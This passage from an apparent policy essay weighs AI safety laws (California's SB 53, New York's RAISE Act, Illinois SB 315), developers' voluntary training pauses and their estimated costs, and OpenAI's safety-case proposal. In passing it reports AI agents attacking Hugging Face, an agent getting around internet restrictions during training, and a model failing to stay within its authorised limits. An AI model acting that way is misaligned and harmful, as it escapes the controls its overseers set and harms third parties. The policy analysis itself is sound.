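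Most of the savings from automating compliance are still to come. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of the argument, acknowledges that it is hard to know how fast costs will fall and that governments face difficult choices in the meantime.

### Restraint that developers chose

Several developers stopped work in 2026 without any public order to do so. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well) that it used to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported on 18 August that this pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

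Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

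Neither company has published a full account of what this cost. As a rough illustration, suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle costs

100,000 × $2 × 24 = $4.8 million a day

or about $67 million over two weeks. That is 67 times California's maximum fine for a violation. The real cost could be lower if the company used the chips for something else, or much higher if it lost customers to a competitor.

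It would be misleading to count such pauses as a burden of regulation, but they had some connection to the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so if the framework calls for a pause when safeguards are inadequate, the developer risks a fine by carrying on. The companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws, much as American nuclear operators did when they set up their own inspectors after Three Mile Island.

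### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI itself wanted mandatory national safety regulation. That month the company also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Under such a rule, a developer would pause training at certain points and resume only after making an adequate argument, based on test results, that continuing was safe enough.

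This resembles nuclear practice more than any existing AI law does. ONR can divide the construction and testing of a British plant into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without its consent. The reason to intervene during AI training is that a model can do harm before release, as the events of July showed. A safety case written just before release would have come too late to prevent them.

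Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that dangerous properties are most likely to appear during training, but add that this is when they are hardest to identify. A regulator would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, and AISI's doubts about writing full safety cases for advanced models may still apply. A strict regulator might therefore stop all frontier training, while a lenient one might accept whatever the developer wrote.

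At the invented price above, the rule would cost a developer $144 million if its chips sat idle during a one-month review. The developer could reduce this cost by scheduling other work for the chips, provided it knew in advance when the review would happen.

OpenAI has an interest in such a rule because it had already paused its own training, and a national requirement would impose similar delays on its rivals. Andreessen would probably see this as a large company trying to keep out smaller ones. But OpenAI would also be giving a regulator the power to stop its most valuable work, which is a lot to give up for an advantage over competitors.

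### Ratchets in both directions

The state laws look somewhat like a ratchet. California gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York then set a 72-hour deadline. Illinois matched New York's deadline and higher fines, and added audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own disclosures to independent verification.

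This growth did not depend on a regulator's fear of blame. A company that operates nationally has to satisfy the strictest state on each point, so a new state law can add to its burden but cannot reduce it. Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws a patchwork, whereas *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) emphasises that all three follow the same template. The shared template seems more important for now, since one set of documents can satisfy most of the requirements.

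A fixed computing threshold can also bring more models under the rules without anyone deciding that it should. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary models will cross the threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that newer models can perform well with less training by taking longer over each answer, so a capable model may fall below it. The revenue threshold limits how many ordinary models the rules cover, but it doesn't extend them to capable models below the computing threshold.

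Other rules have become weaker. SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care that was in SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July, although the law that postponed them also added new bans on sexual imagery.

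State rules could loosen further. The law firm Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. If equivalent federal rules existed, California and Illinois would let developers follow them to meet some or all of their state duties.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs how it develops dangerous models. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version, the policy's third, relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

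Competition is the obvious explanation for Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but SB 53 may also have made such pledges less attractive. Since January, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The timing does not show that the law influenced Anthropic. Dropping the pledge also did not rule out a pause, since the company stopped some of its training six months later.

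### Why it is too early to tell

A few years of light AI safety rules cannot refute the claim that regulatory burdens build up over decades. By the early 1960s, American reactor builders had also worked under a licensing system for several years without much apparent harm, and Crawford thinks the damage began later that decade. In drug regulation, 32 years passed between the law against fraudulent products and the requirement to show that drugs were safe.

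Early compliance costs could look much the same with or without a ratchet. If a developer spent $1 million on compliance in the first year and a ratchet raised this by 10 per cent a year, the cost after three years would be $1.33 million. The extra $330,000 would be almost invisible in the accounts of a company that spends billions. The cost would reach $6.7 million after 20 years and $45 million after 40 years.

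AI develops much faster than reactors do, so five years may cover several generations of models, but legislatures and agencies do not necessarily move faster as a result. No AI accident has yet killed many people under the present laws, and Crawford would expect the laws to tighten most after one. Illinois signed its law before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its audits are not an example of rules tightening after an incident.

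Reviews required by the laws will add some evidence. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers. Starting in January 2029, a year after the first audits become compulsory, the Illinois agency must recommend any changes to the state's law.
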